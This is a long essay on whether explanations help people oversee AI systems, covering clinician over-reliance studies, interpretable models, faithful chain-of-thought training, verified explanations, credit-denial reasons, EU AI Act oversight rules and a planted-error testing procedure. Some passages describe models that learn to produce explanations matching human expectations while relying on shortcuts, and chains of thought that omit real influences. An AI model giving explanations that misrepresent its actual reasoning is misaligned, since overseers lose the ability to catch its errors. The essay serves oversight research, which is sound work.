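Other studies suggest that explanations increase agreement with a model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every kind of explanation has been shown to affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

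Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. The same review describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

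### The cost of checking

The leading account of these results, associated with a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, is that people over-rely on a model because they choose to accept its output when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task again.

Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as losing an hour of work. It is then worth spending up to six minutes to check an answer. If the only way to check is to redo the task, which takes ten minutes, a reasonable person will accept the answer unchecked, but she will check it if an explanation lets her do so reliably in two minutes.

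An explanation can also discourage checking. If it convinces her that the model is wrong only 2% of the time, checking seems worth only 1.2 minutes, so she won't spend even two. This might be what happened with the citations. A citation makes an answer easier to check, but it also makes checking seem less necessary.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model classifies 391 as not prime and gives 17 × 23 = 391 as its explanation, a reader can check the answer with one multiplication. An attribution that highlighted the final digit would save the reader no work. The factorization is useful even if the model did not use it to reach its answer.

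Heatmaps rarely let readers check a model's answer without redoing the task themselves. To find out whether a highlighted patch of lung shows pneumonia, a radiologist has to examine the X-ray, as she would have without the model. The fraud analysts likewise had to review the same transaction data, and they had six coloured features to read as well.

Direct evidence for the account in medicine is limited. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. The fact-checking experiment fits the account only in part. In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the evidence and ignored the AI, as one would expect when the task is easy to do without help. In the main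 experiment, people who saw explanations opened fewer documents but accepted wrong verdicts about as often as those who did not.

Effort doesn't explain everything, either, because easier checking helps only readers who can recognize a bad explanation. The clinicians could see without extra work that a heatmap highlighted bones, but they also had to understand what the highlighting meant and conclude that the model's reasoning was wrong. Jabbour makes a similar point in the University of Michigan's account of the study.

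### When explanations do help

More optimistic researchers argue that many experiments have tested the wrong kind of explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues for written explanations, which can help physicians understand and verify the reasons for a diagnosis. Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can state a reason, such as a raised white cell count, that a doctor can check against the patient's record.

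Warren and colleagues add that explanations should refer to specific evidence that people can easily access. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead people. In Warren and colleagues' own study, explanations tied to passages in the documents did not measurably increase over-reliance, and some participants said they had noticed a mistake because the explanation didn't match the evidence. Warren and colleagues also acknowledge that selective quotation could be highly persuasive and may be harder to notice in longer documents.

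The husky experiment supports the narrower claim that heatmaps can teach people how a model behaves if the model relies on something visible that they can name. The results with TCAV suggest that they must also already suspect a particular fault.

Some favourable results can't show whether explanations help people catch errors, because the experiments included no errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people agree with it more will also make them more accurate. The study acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects and impair performance.

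The fraud analysts asked for context showing how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, so they could learn over time when to trust them. They also wanted the explanations to change the interface and direct them to the relevant parts of a transaction, which would save time.

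## Can a model be designed so that its explanations have all three properties?

The clinicians and fraud analysts in these experiments had to use explanations of finished models, but developers have more options. They can choose a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, train a complex model so that its explanations improve, or limit explanations to claims they have tested on the model. None of these approaches achieves all three properties.

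### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She disputes the common belief that this must make predictions worse. She reasons that if many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The argument is strongest for tabular data, where features such as income and age already have a clear meaning.

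Suppose a bank approves anyone who scores at least three points on this rule:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of at least $40,000 | 2 |
| No missed payments in the past year | 2 |
| Debts below $10,000 | 1 |

The rule is completely faithful because it is the model, and anyone can work out every decision from it. Readers can still misinterpret it. The bank approves everyone who meets at least two of the three conditions, because any two add up to at least three points and no single condition does. All three therefore count equally, but a reader could conclude from the points that debt matters half as much as income.

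Retraining on new data may change the rule. It could assign one point to income and two to debt, which would make the rule look different without changing any decisions. It could also replace debt with the debt-to-income ratio, which would change some decisions. Short rules are especially prone to such swaps because they can often include only one of two correlated features.

The rule's usefulness depends on the reader. An applicant who meets only the income condition can see that she needs either a year without missed payments or lower debts. A loan officer looking for mistakes gets less help, because the rule gives the same reasons for approving a borrower who will repay and one who won't. It does show her what the bank isn't considering, such as a recent job loss, but only an experiment could show whether loan officers would use the rule to spot such omissions.

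Designing a model to be interpretable seems to reduce its accuracy slightly in some cases. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) compared several models that predict which customers will leave a bank. A sparse decision tree, which uses only a few features, had an AUC of 0.892, compared with 0.906 for the winner of a public competition on the same data. In a second task, predicting clicks on live streams, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.833 for the best specialised neural network.

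### Readable models for images and language

A scoring rule needs features with a fixed meaning, and pixels don't have one. A bright pixel may belong to a rib in one X-ray and to a hospital marker in another. Words also change meaning with context. A concept bottleneck model tries to avoid this problem by working in two stages. A neural network first scores the input for concepts that people have named, and then a simple function computes the output from those scores.

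Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept layer just before the model's output. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of contributions. For example, a score of 2.8 for "loan" might consist of 2.1 from a finance concept, 0.4 from a housing concept and 0.3 from an unlabelled part, so removing the finance concept would leave exactly 0.7.

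The training method also makes ablation more reliable. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked words, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data.

When Madsen and colleagues compared models with equal computing budgets, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as the models got larger. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own results.

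The exact sum explains only the last step, not why the network detected the finance concept. That detection depends on the billions of weights before the concept layer. An X-ray model with the same design might attribute a diagnosis to the concept "cloudy left lung" even though the network had inferred that concept from the marker in the corner.

### Explanations that guide the prediction

Li goes further than Rudin and claims that a model can become more accurate by explaining itself. In Li's system, RashomonLLM, a language model writes rules from labelled examples, uses them to predict new cases, and revises them after seeing its errors. The system repeats this from about 50 starting prompts, hiding a random fifth of the features in each round, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations. Like averaging over an ensemble of models, this should make the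 final explanation more stable.

In the live-stream experiment, half of the cases were clicks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model, one pass, no rules | 65.0% |
| Repeated training with an irrelevant explanation | 71.1% |
| Best specialised neural network | 76.1% |
| Full RashomonLLM | 77.1% |

The full system's accuracy suggests that readable rules can contain enough information for a system to compete with strong models. It doesn't show that explaining makes a trained model more accurate, because the language model learns from the data mainly through the rules and has had little training without them. The comparison with an irrelevant explanation is also unfair, since the prompt instructs the language model to rely strictly on the patterns it is given.

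Even with that handicap, the version with an irrelevant explanation scored 21 percentage points above guessing, compared with 27 for the full system. Much of what drives the predictions may therefore not be in the rules.

Li also uses "faithful" in a different sense, for an explanation that is close to the true relationships in the data. By that definition, a heatmap of the lungs could be a faithful explanation of the X-ray classifier that looked only at the marker, because the disease does affect the lungs. Li calls an explanation "useful" if it helps a model predict, and leaves the question of whether people find it useful to future work. Five runs with different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy, but Li doesn't report whether the explanations were stable across runs. The experiments are evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but they don't establish any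 of the three properties.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Developers can also use explanations to change what a model learns. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system called EluciDebug, which sorted emails into categories such as work and personal. It showed users how much each word contributed and let them reduce the weight of a word that shouldn't matter. The classifier was simple enough that changing a weight corrected both the model and the explanation.

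A neural network has no single weight for each word or object. Researchers instead ask people to mark the relevant part of each training example, and then minimise

prediction loss + λ × explanation loss.

The explanation loss measures how much the network's attribution differs from what people marked, and λ sets the weight of this loss. A network can reduce the loss by relying on the right evidence, but it may also learn to produce attributions that match the marks more closely while still relying on the wrong evidence.

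*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested this with pictures of clothes placed on photographic backgrounds. The researchers added shortcuts that usually matched the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. Some networks learned with a penalty that pushed their attributions towards the clothes. Others also trained on copies of the images that showed only the clothes.

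The penalties increased the clothes' share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points on average. But on images where the shortcut no longer worked, they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on the clothes alone raised it by up to 4.8. These gains may be overestimates, because the researchers chose λ for each method by its accuracy on the same test images.

Neither method reliably made explanations more faithful. The researchers measured faithfulness with an ablation test that altered pixels in the order the explanation ranked them. In the experiment where the background matched the clothing 95% of the time, training on the clothes alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

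A model can improve while its explanation becomes less faithful, if the explanation changes more than the model does. Suppose a network gets 90% of its evidence from the coloured square, and its heatmap assigns 90% of the importance there. Training then reduces the network's reliance on the square to 50% and the square's share of the heatmap to 20%. The network has improved, but the heatmap now understates its reliance on the square by 30 percentage points. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* suggests that something like this happened when the researchers combined several training methods.

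Training on the relevant region also works only if the shortcut lies outside it. A hospital could stop its classifier from using corner markers by training it on the lungs alone, but the classifier could still use a difference in brightness between two scanners. In the experiment, the gains were smaller for the tint, which covered the clothes as well as the background.

### Training a chain of thought to be faithful

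In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models directly on measures of faithfulness. For each question, they generated several chains of thought, scored them with one measure, and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. In some runs, they did this by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. They then checked whether the other measures improved too.

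Most of the measures are step tests that record how much the probability of the original answer falls. It should fall if the tester inserts a mistake or cuts the reasoning short, but not if she only rewords it. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Trained on | Mistake inserted (higher is better) | Reasoning cut short (higher is better) | Reasoning reworded (0 is best) |
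|---|---|---|---|
| No faithfulness measure | 0.097 | 0.121 | −0.022 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.191 | 0.119 | −0.038 |
| Rewording | 0.097 | 0.150 | −0.012 |

Training on inserted mistakes nearly doubled the score on that test but worsened the result on the rewording test. Across all models and datasets, the rewording result worsened in 8 of 12 comparisons. A model that learns to respond to changes in its reasoning may also respond to harmless ones, so improving one kind of faithfulness could make explanations less robust to wording. The evidence is weak because chance alone would produce 8 or more such results out of 12 about 19% of the time.

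Another measure tests the model by changing it instead of the text. The tester makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training on this measure improved scores on the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. Sun and colleagues excluded one model's results with one training method from this count. This measure seems to be the better training target, but training on it raised the score on the measure itself only slightly, by about 0.05 on the science questions and 0.03 on a set of logic questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

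The training didn't appear to cost accuracy, which improved in every science configuration and barely changed on average for the logic questions.

All these measures test whether the model depends on what it writes, not whether it leaves out something important. Sun and colleagues excluded hint tests because the results depend on how the tester decides whether the model has acknowledged the hint. The study also had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the new explanations are more useful.

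### Explanations tested by running the model

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, leave the model unchanged and check what an explanation claims about it. Their system, FAX, works in four steps:

1. A language model drafts an explanation with the help of SHAP and other tools.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims and flags those that rest on unreliable tools or its own general knowledge.
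3. It tests each flagged claim by running the model on edited inputs, with up to three tool calls per claim.
4. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits the unresolved ones or states that they are uncertain.

In one example from the survival game Crafter, the draft explanation is that an AI player made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. FAX can remove the iron from the scene and run the player again. The claim fails if the player still makes the pickaxe.

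Kim and colleagues trained three players with different goals and asked 41 questions about them. A language model read each explanation and wrote five predictions about what the player would do in edited scenes, and the researchers ran the player to check them. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 17% without the testing step and 18% when the language model was asked to reflect on its draft instead. When the researchers scored the versions again on identical drafts, FAX was 22 percentage points better than reflection (95% confidence interval 16 to 28). The unverified explanations were just as fluent and relevant, so a reader would have had no obvious reason to distrust them.

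More than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were still wrong. The test may also favour FAX, because an explanation that describes the result of a simple edit makes the result of a similar edit easy to predict. Kim and colleagues accept that explanations can make their own tests easier. They also didn't compare FAX with a system that ran the player equally often without testing specific claims.

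On three familiar tabular datasets, FAX had no such advantage. It scored 70%, compared with 71% without verification and 74% for a language model without explanation tools. The language model could probably guess how a typical classifier would behave on such well-known data. When Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature, FAX scored 71%, compared with 67% without verification.

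Verification also increased the number of tokens FAX used per question in the game, from 14,900 to about 38,700. In other applications, the tester must also be able to edit the inputs and run the model repeatedly.

An explanation can pass a test for one case and fail the same test for a nearly identical one. Suppose a bank's risk score is the larger of two warning signals, one of which measures debt. Slightly raising the debt signal raises the score of an applicant whose debt signal is the larger one, but may not change the score of a similar applicant whose other signal is slightly larger. Reporting how often the explanation holds among similar applicants would be more informative, but would require running the model more times.

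The tests can also reject real causes. When both features are present in the "or" model, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a system would reject both unless it also tested removing them together.

Other claims pass the test even though it supports only part of them. If removing the iron does stop the player from making a pickaxe, the iron affected the player's decision. That doesn't show that the player was trying to gather iron, since it might have learned to treat iron as a sign of something else nearby.

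Finally, a verified claim may be irrelevant. "Turning the X-ray upside down changes the prediction" may be true of many classifiers, but it wouldn't help a radiologist discover that this one relies on the hospital marker. Testing can remove false claims from a draft, but it doesn't guarantee that the draft mentions the marker. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that FAX can miss relevant factors, and warn that people may supervise a model less closely if its explanations seem authoritative. They haven't yet tested FAX's explanations on people.

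## Which mix of properties does an overseer need to catch failures?

No design guarantees all three properties, so an overseer has to decide which ones she needs, and that depends on which failures she is trying to catch. A model can give a wrong answer in one case, rely on a shortcut in many cases, or start to behave differently after an update. She may also have to give reasons to the people affected by the model's decisions. This duty is separate from catching failures, because a lender owes a refused applicant its reasons even when the refusal was correct.

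| Task | Indispensable | Can be relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a wrong answer | Utility: the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones | Faithfulness, if she can check the answer itself |
| Find a shortcut | Faithfulness over many cases | Stability of any single explanation |
| Notice a change after an update | Faithfulness to both versions, and little random variation in the explainer | Stability from one version to the next |
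| Give a person reasons | Faithfulness to the model that made the decision | Stability when the lender retrains the model |

To catch a wrong answer, a reviewer needs information about the case more than about the model. Suppose a model reads a company's accounts and reports that the company paid an invoice twice. If it links to the two payments in the bank's records, an accountant can check them in a minute. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's calculations would take her far longer to read and leave her no surer about the payments. The model need not have used those two records, but they must be genuine, so the link should lead to the bank's own records rather than the model's quotation of them.

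Such evidence is harder to supply when the model reports that the company made no duplicate payments, because no pair of records can prove that. A faithful explanation could help here. It might show that the model compares only invoice numbers and would therefore miss a duplicate with a mistyped number.

An overseer needs faithful explanations to find a shortcut, because the fault is in how the model reaches its answers and may not cause errors until the model is used at a new hospital. Stability matters less because she looks at many explanations together. If heatmaps highlight the hospital marker in 700 of 1,000 scans and other areas in the remaining 300, she has good reason to swap the markers and see whether the predictions change.

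After an update, the overseer has to distinguish a change in the model from noise in the explainer. She can run the explainer twice on the old model, using the same 1,000 cases, and count how often the top reason changes. Suppose it changes in 80 cases. If she then compares the old model with the new one on the same cases and finds 85 changes, the explanations give her no evidence that the model's reasons have changed. Finding 230 changes would be evidence that they have. An explanation that averages over many versions of the model would hide that change.

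Ordinary retraining can swap two correlated features, so not every change is a fault. The developers can retrain the old model several times with different random seeds to find out how many changes are normal. Caraker and colleagues use at least five models in their test for unstable rankings. The overseer should also compare the two versions' outputs, which doesn't require explanations.

### Explanations must look different when the model is wrong

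For catching individual errors, an explanation is useful if it makes a reviewer suspicious of wrong outputs more often than of right ones. Take 1,000 cases in which the model makes 50 errors, and assume that rechecking a case always reveals whether the output was wrong. If the explanations raise suspicion in 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct cases, the reviewer rechecks

0.60 × 50 + 0.10 × 950 = 30 + 95 = 125 cases

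and finds 30 errors. If she had chosen 125 cases at random, she would have found about 6.

| Suspicious when wrong | Suspicious when right | Rechecks | Errors found | Errors found by as many random rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 125 | 30 | about 6 |
| 40% | 20% | 210 | 20 | about 11 |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 5 | 5 |

The ratio of the two rates determines how many rechecks it takes to find an error. Before the reviewer sees an explanation, the odds that an output is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. If 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones have suspicious explanations, a suspicious explanation multiplies those odds by 6, and about one recheck in four finds an error. If the rates are 40% and 20%, it only doubles the odds, and each error takes more than ten rechecks to find on average. If the rates are equal, the odds stay at 1 to 19, however accurately the explanation describes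 the model.

Reviewers also have to act on their suspicions. At the 60% and 10% rates, if they recheck only half of the suspicious cases, they find 15 errors with about 63 rechecks. Each recheck is as likely to find an error as before, but 35 errors get through instead of 20. More time for rechecking might solve this problem, but a more faithful explanation probably wouldn't.

The same explanations are much less efficient when errors are rare. With 5 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer would have to recheck about 103 cases to find 3 of the errors.

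Instability is harmful here because it brings the two rates closer together. Suppose random sampling makes the explanation arbitrary in half the cases, and an arbitrary explanation looks suspicious 35% of the time whether the output is right or wrong. The rates then change from 60% to 47.5% for wrong outputs and from 10% to 22.5% for right ones, and the reviewer has to recheck about 238 cases to find 24 errors.

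The explanations must also help the overseer catch errors that her other signals miss. If she catches 30 errors with the explanations but would have caught 25 of them from the model's confidence score, the explanations contribute only five.

To detect a shortcut, an overseer needs to compare explanations from different models. An overseer can't tell right outputs from wrong ones using a heatmap that highlights the hospital marker, but that heatmap looks very different from the heatmap of a classifier that uses the lungs.

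### A weighted average or a minimum for each property?

Developers sometimes combine several properties into one score, as the Madagascar audit did with its Trust Score. The danger is that a success on one property can hide a failure on another. Two invented methods show how, with utility measured as the difference between the two rates of suspicion:

| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Utility | Average |
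|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.57 |

Method A has the highest average score, although it is no better than random rechecking at finding errors. Giving utility half the weight would put method B ahead, by 0.55 to 0.46. But even with that weighting, a method with no utility could score as much as 0.50.

An overseer could instead set minimum scores of 0.5 for faithfulness, 0.5 for robustness and 0.3 for utility, which method A fails and method B passes. Minimum scores make most sense when a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on another. For example, if reviewers can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, making the explanations more stable won't help them.

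Averages have advantages too. A minimum is always somewhat arbitrary, and the measurements compared with it are uncertain. Suppose explanations must catch at least half of 50 test errors. Explanations that would catch 60% of errors in the long run fail this test about 6% of the time, and explanations that would catch only 45% pass it about 28% of the time. A strict minimum for robustness might also exclude a method that falls just short but catches twice as many errors as any other. And if every method fails at least one minimum, an average still ranks them.

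When a missed error could kill someone, setting minimum levels is the safer rule, as long as the overseer sets them only for the properties her task requires. For example, requiring explanations to stay stable across model versions would exclude those that could alert her to a change in the model.

She can then compare the methods that pass by how many hours they save and how many they add in rechecking, which is easier to interpret than an average of scores. Suppose a recheck takes 10 minutes and a missed error creates 5 hours of work. At the 60% and 10% rates, the explanations save 150 hours and add about 21 hours of rechecking. At 40% and 20%, they save 100 hours and add 35 hours of rechecking.

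### Choosing a test of faithfulness

A minimum for faithfulness means little until someone has chosen a test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega's *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines three common tests, necessity, sufficiency and infidelity, and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity checks how well an attribution predicts changes in the model's output. It multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature, adds up the results and compares the total with the actual change in output.

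Shanklin and colleagues don't consider any one test the correct one, because an attribution doesn't specify what it claims. If it ranks debt first, that could mean that the bank would have approved the applicant without the debt, that the debt alone was enough for a refusal, or that her score would change in proportion to her debt. They therefore break each test down into three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
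- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results of the comparisons.

An overseer can choose what to change in the input and what to report based on the failure she is worried about. If she suspects that zip code drives a lender's refusals, she could change only the zip code in each application and report the share of decisions that reverse. The average change in the score would be less informative, because an average of 0.01 could mean that zip code hardly matters to anyone or that it moves the score by a full point for one applicant in a hundred.

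The paper's main case is Wells Fargo's procedure for selecting the reasons given in an American credit-denial notice. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. It groups related features into factors, so several measures of credit history might form one factor. It then uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and lists the factors that contribute most.

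The choice of reference profile can determine which reasons an explanation gives. Suppose a bank calculates risk as debt minus one-fifth of income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone with a risk of 3 or less. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $15,000 has a risk of 7.

| Reference profile | Risk | Gap due to income | Gap due to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $42,000, owes $11,000 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
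| Earns $90,000, owes $10,000 | −8 | 10 | 5 |

The applicant's main problem is her debt when she is compared with someone who only just qualifies, and her income when she is compared with the high earner. Both comparisons are accurate, but she could qualify by owing $4,000 less, whereas through income alone she would have to earn $20,000 more.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs these notices, gives a similar comparison as an example. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile.

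Features that act together cause a harder problem. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk, measured on a logarithmic scale, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of other factors. Shapley values split the joint effect evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would reduce the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the applicant needed a reduction of 3.5 and the lender had an incorrect figure for her credit use, correcting that figure would get her approved, but the notice would give her no reason to check it.

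Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately doesn't always work either. If either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, as in the "or" model, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't claim to have a rule that resolves this.

Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, and it may not omit a principal one. The lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty to give reasons applies in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains in force.

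Accurate reasons matter even to people who can't improve their applications. Congress intended the notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the basis of their decisions. If lenders could cite any harmless reason, they could hide refusals based on a protected characteristic.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

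The transparency rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page require that a deployer be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output, so the article doesn't require every high-risk system to produce explanations.

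Caraker and colleagues argue that providers would have to disclose an unstable feature ranking as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" under Article 13(3)(b)(ii). But that clause covers circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and a ranking can be unstable without affecting any of these. The next clause, on risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, would be a better basis for their argument. It could apply if a deployer used the ranking to check for discrimination.

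Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
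- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Neither article sets a standard for how faithful explanations must be or what share of errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, including those on data governance and accuracy. Overseers should therefore expect errors that earlier checks have missed.

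The provision on automation bias is especially hard to turn into a test. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias, and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong output, so counting how many wrong outputs reviewers reject would give a regulator firmer evidence than checking whether they know about the bias.

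These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

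A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An older credit model might therefore never have to comply if retraining doesn't count as a significant change.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. This article is outside the postponed sections, and the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But Article 86 covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

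### Testing with planted errors

An overseer who wants to know whether explanations help her reviewers catch failures could follow this procedure:

1. List the failures that matter and what each would cost. For each one, choose the property, the test and the minimum level before seeing any results.
2. Test the model directly. Swap hospital markers or zip codes, and measure accuracy separately for each site and group of people.
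3. Test the explainer. Replace the model's weights with random numbers to confirm that the explanations change, run the explainer twice to measure its noise, and apply the chosen test of faithfulness.
4. Plant known errors among the reviewers' ordinary cases. Count how many they reject, and how many correct outputs they reject as well.
5. Give the same cases and outputs to comparable reviewers without the explanations.
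6. Deploy the system only if it meets every minimum. After that, regularly recheck a random sample of the cases that nobody found suspicious.
7. Repeat the tests after every update, using both the old cases and new errors.

The planted errors should be mistakes the model itself makes. If a tester changes a correct "healthy" to "disease", the explainer has to justify an output the model never gave, and its explanation may look odd for that reason alone. Instead, she can use old cases where the model contradicts a confirmed diagnosis. She can also cause errors by altering the input, for instance by pasting another hospital's marker onto a scan.

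Errors should be about as common in the test as in ordinary work, because reviewers may look harder if they keep finding them. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Someone else must hold the correct answers and make sure no patient receives treatment based on a planted error.

The test needs many cases if the error rate is realistic. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a test with 50 errors needs about 1,000 cases. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from about 46% to 74%. If reviewers without explanations catch 20, the estimated benefit of explanations is 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 39. Halving these intervals would take four times as many cases, and differences between reviewers add uncertainty.

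The random sample in step 6 is needed because reviewers can't learn about the errors they miss by rechecking only suspicious cases. At the 60% and 10% rates, 875 cases raise no suspicion, and 20 of them are wrong. If the overseer rechecks 100 of the 875 at random and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the group's error rate is below 3%, which still allows for about 26 missed errors.

After an update, the old cases show what has changed, but they can't fully measure how well reviewers catch the new version's errors, because it may avoid the old errors and make others that nobody has seen.

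Planted errors also measure detection only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Other failures may not show up in explanations at all, so the overseer needs further checks:

| What explanations can miss | Check that covers it |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training data, which the model has learned to reproduce | Compare outputs with later outcomes or independent diagnoses |
| Cases unlike the training data | Test the model on local data and watch for changes in the inputs |
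| Influences or actions that a chain of thought leaves out, especially as monitorability declines | Run the model on altered inputs and inspect its actions |
| Harm that occurs before anyone reads the explanation | Require approval for irreversible actions and provide a way to stop the system |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Compare refusal rates and error rates between groups |

A reviewer who checks one case at a time can easily miss unequal treatment. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of applicants from one district and 15% from another, although people in both are equally likely to repay. Every refusal notice might truthfully cite high debt, which is more common in the first district but doesn't make people there less likely to repay. The reviewer could read hundreds of these notices without finding a false one, but would see the difference by comparing the two refusal rates.
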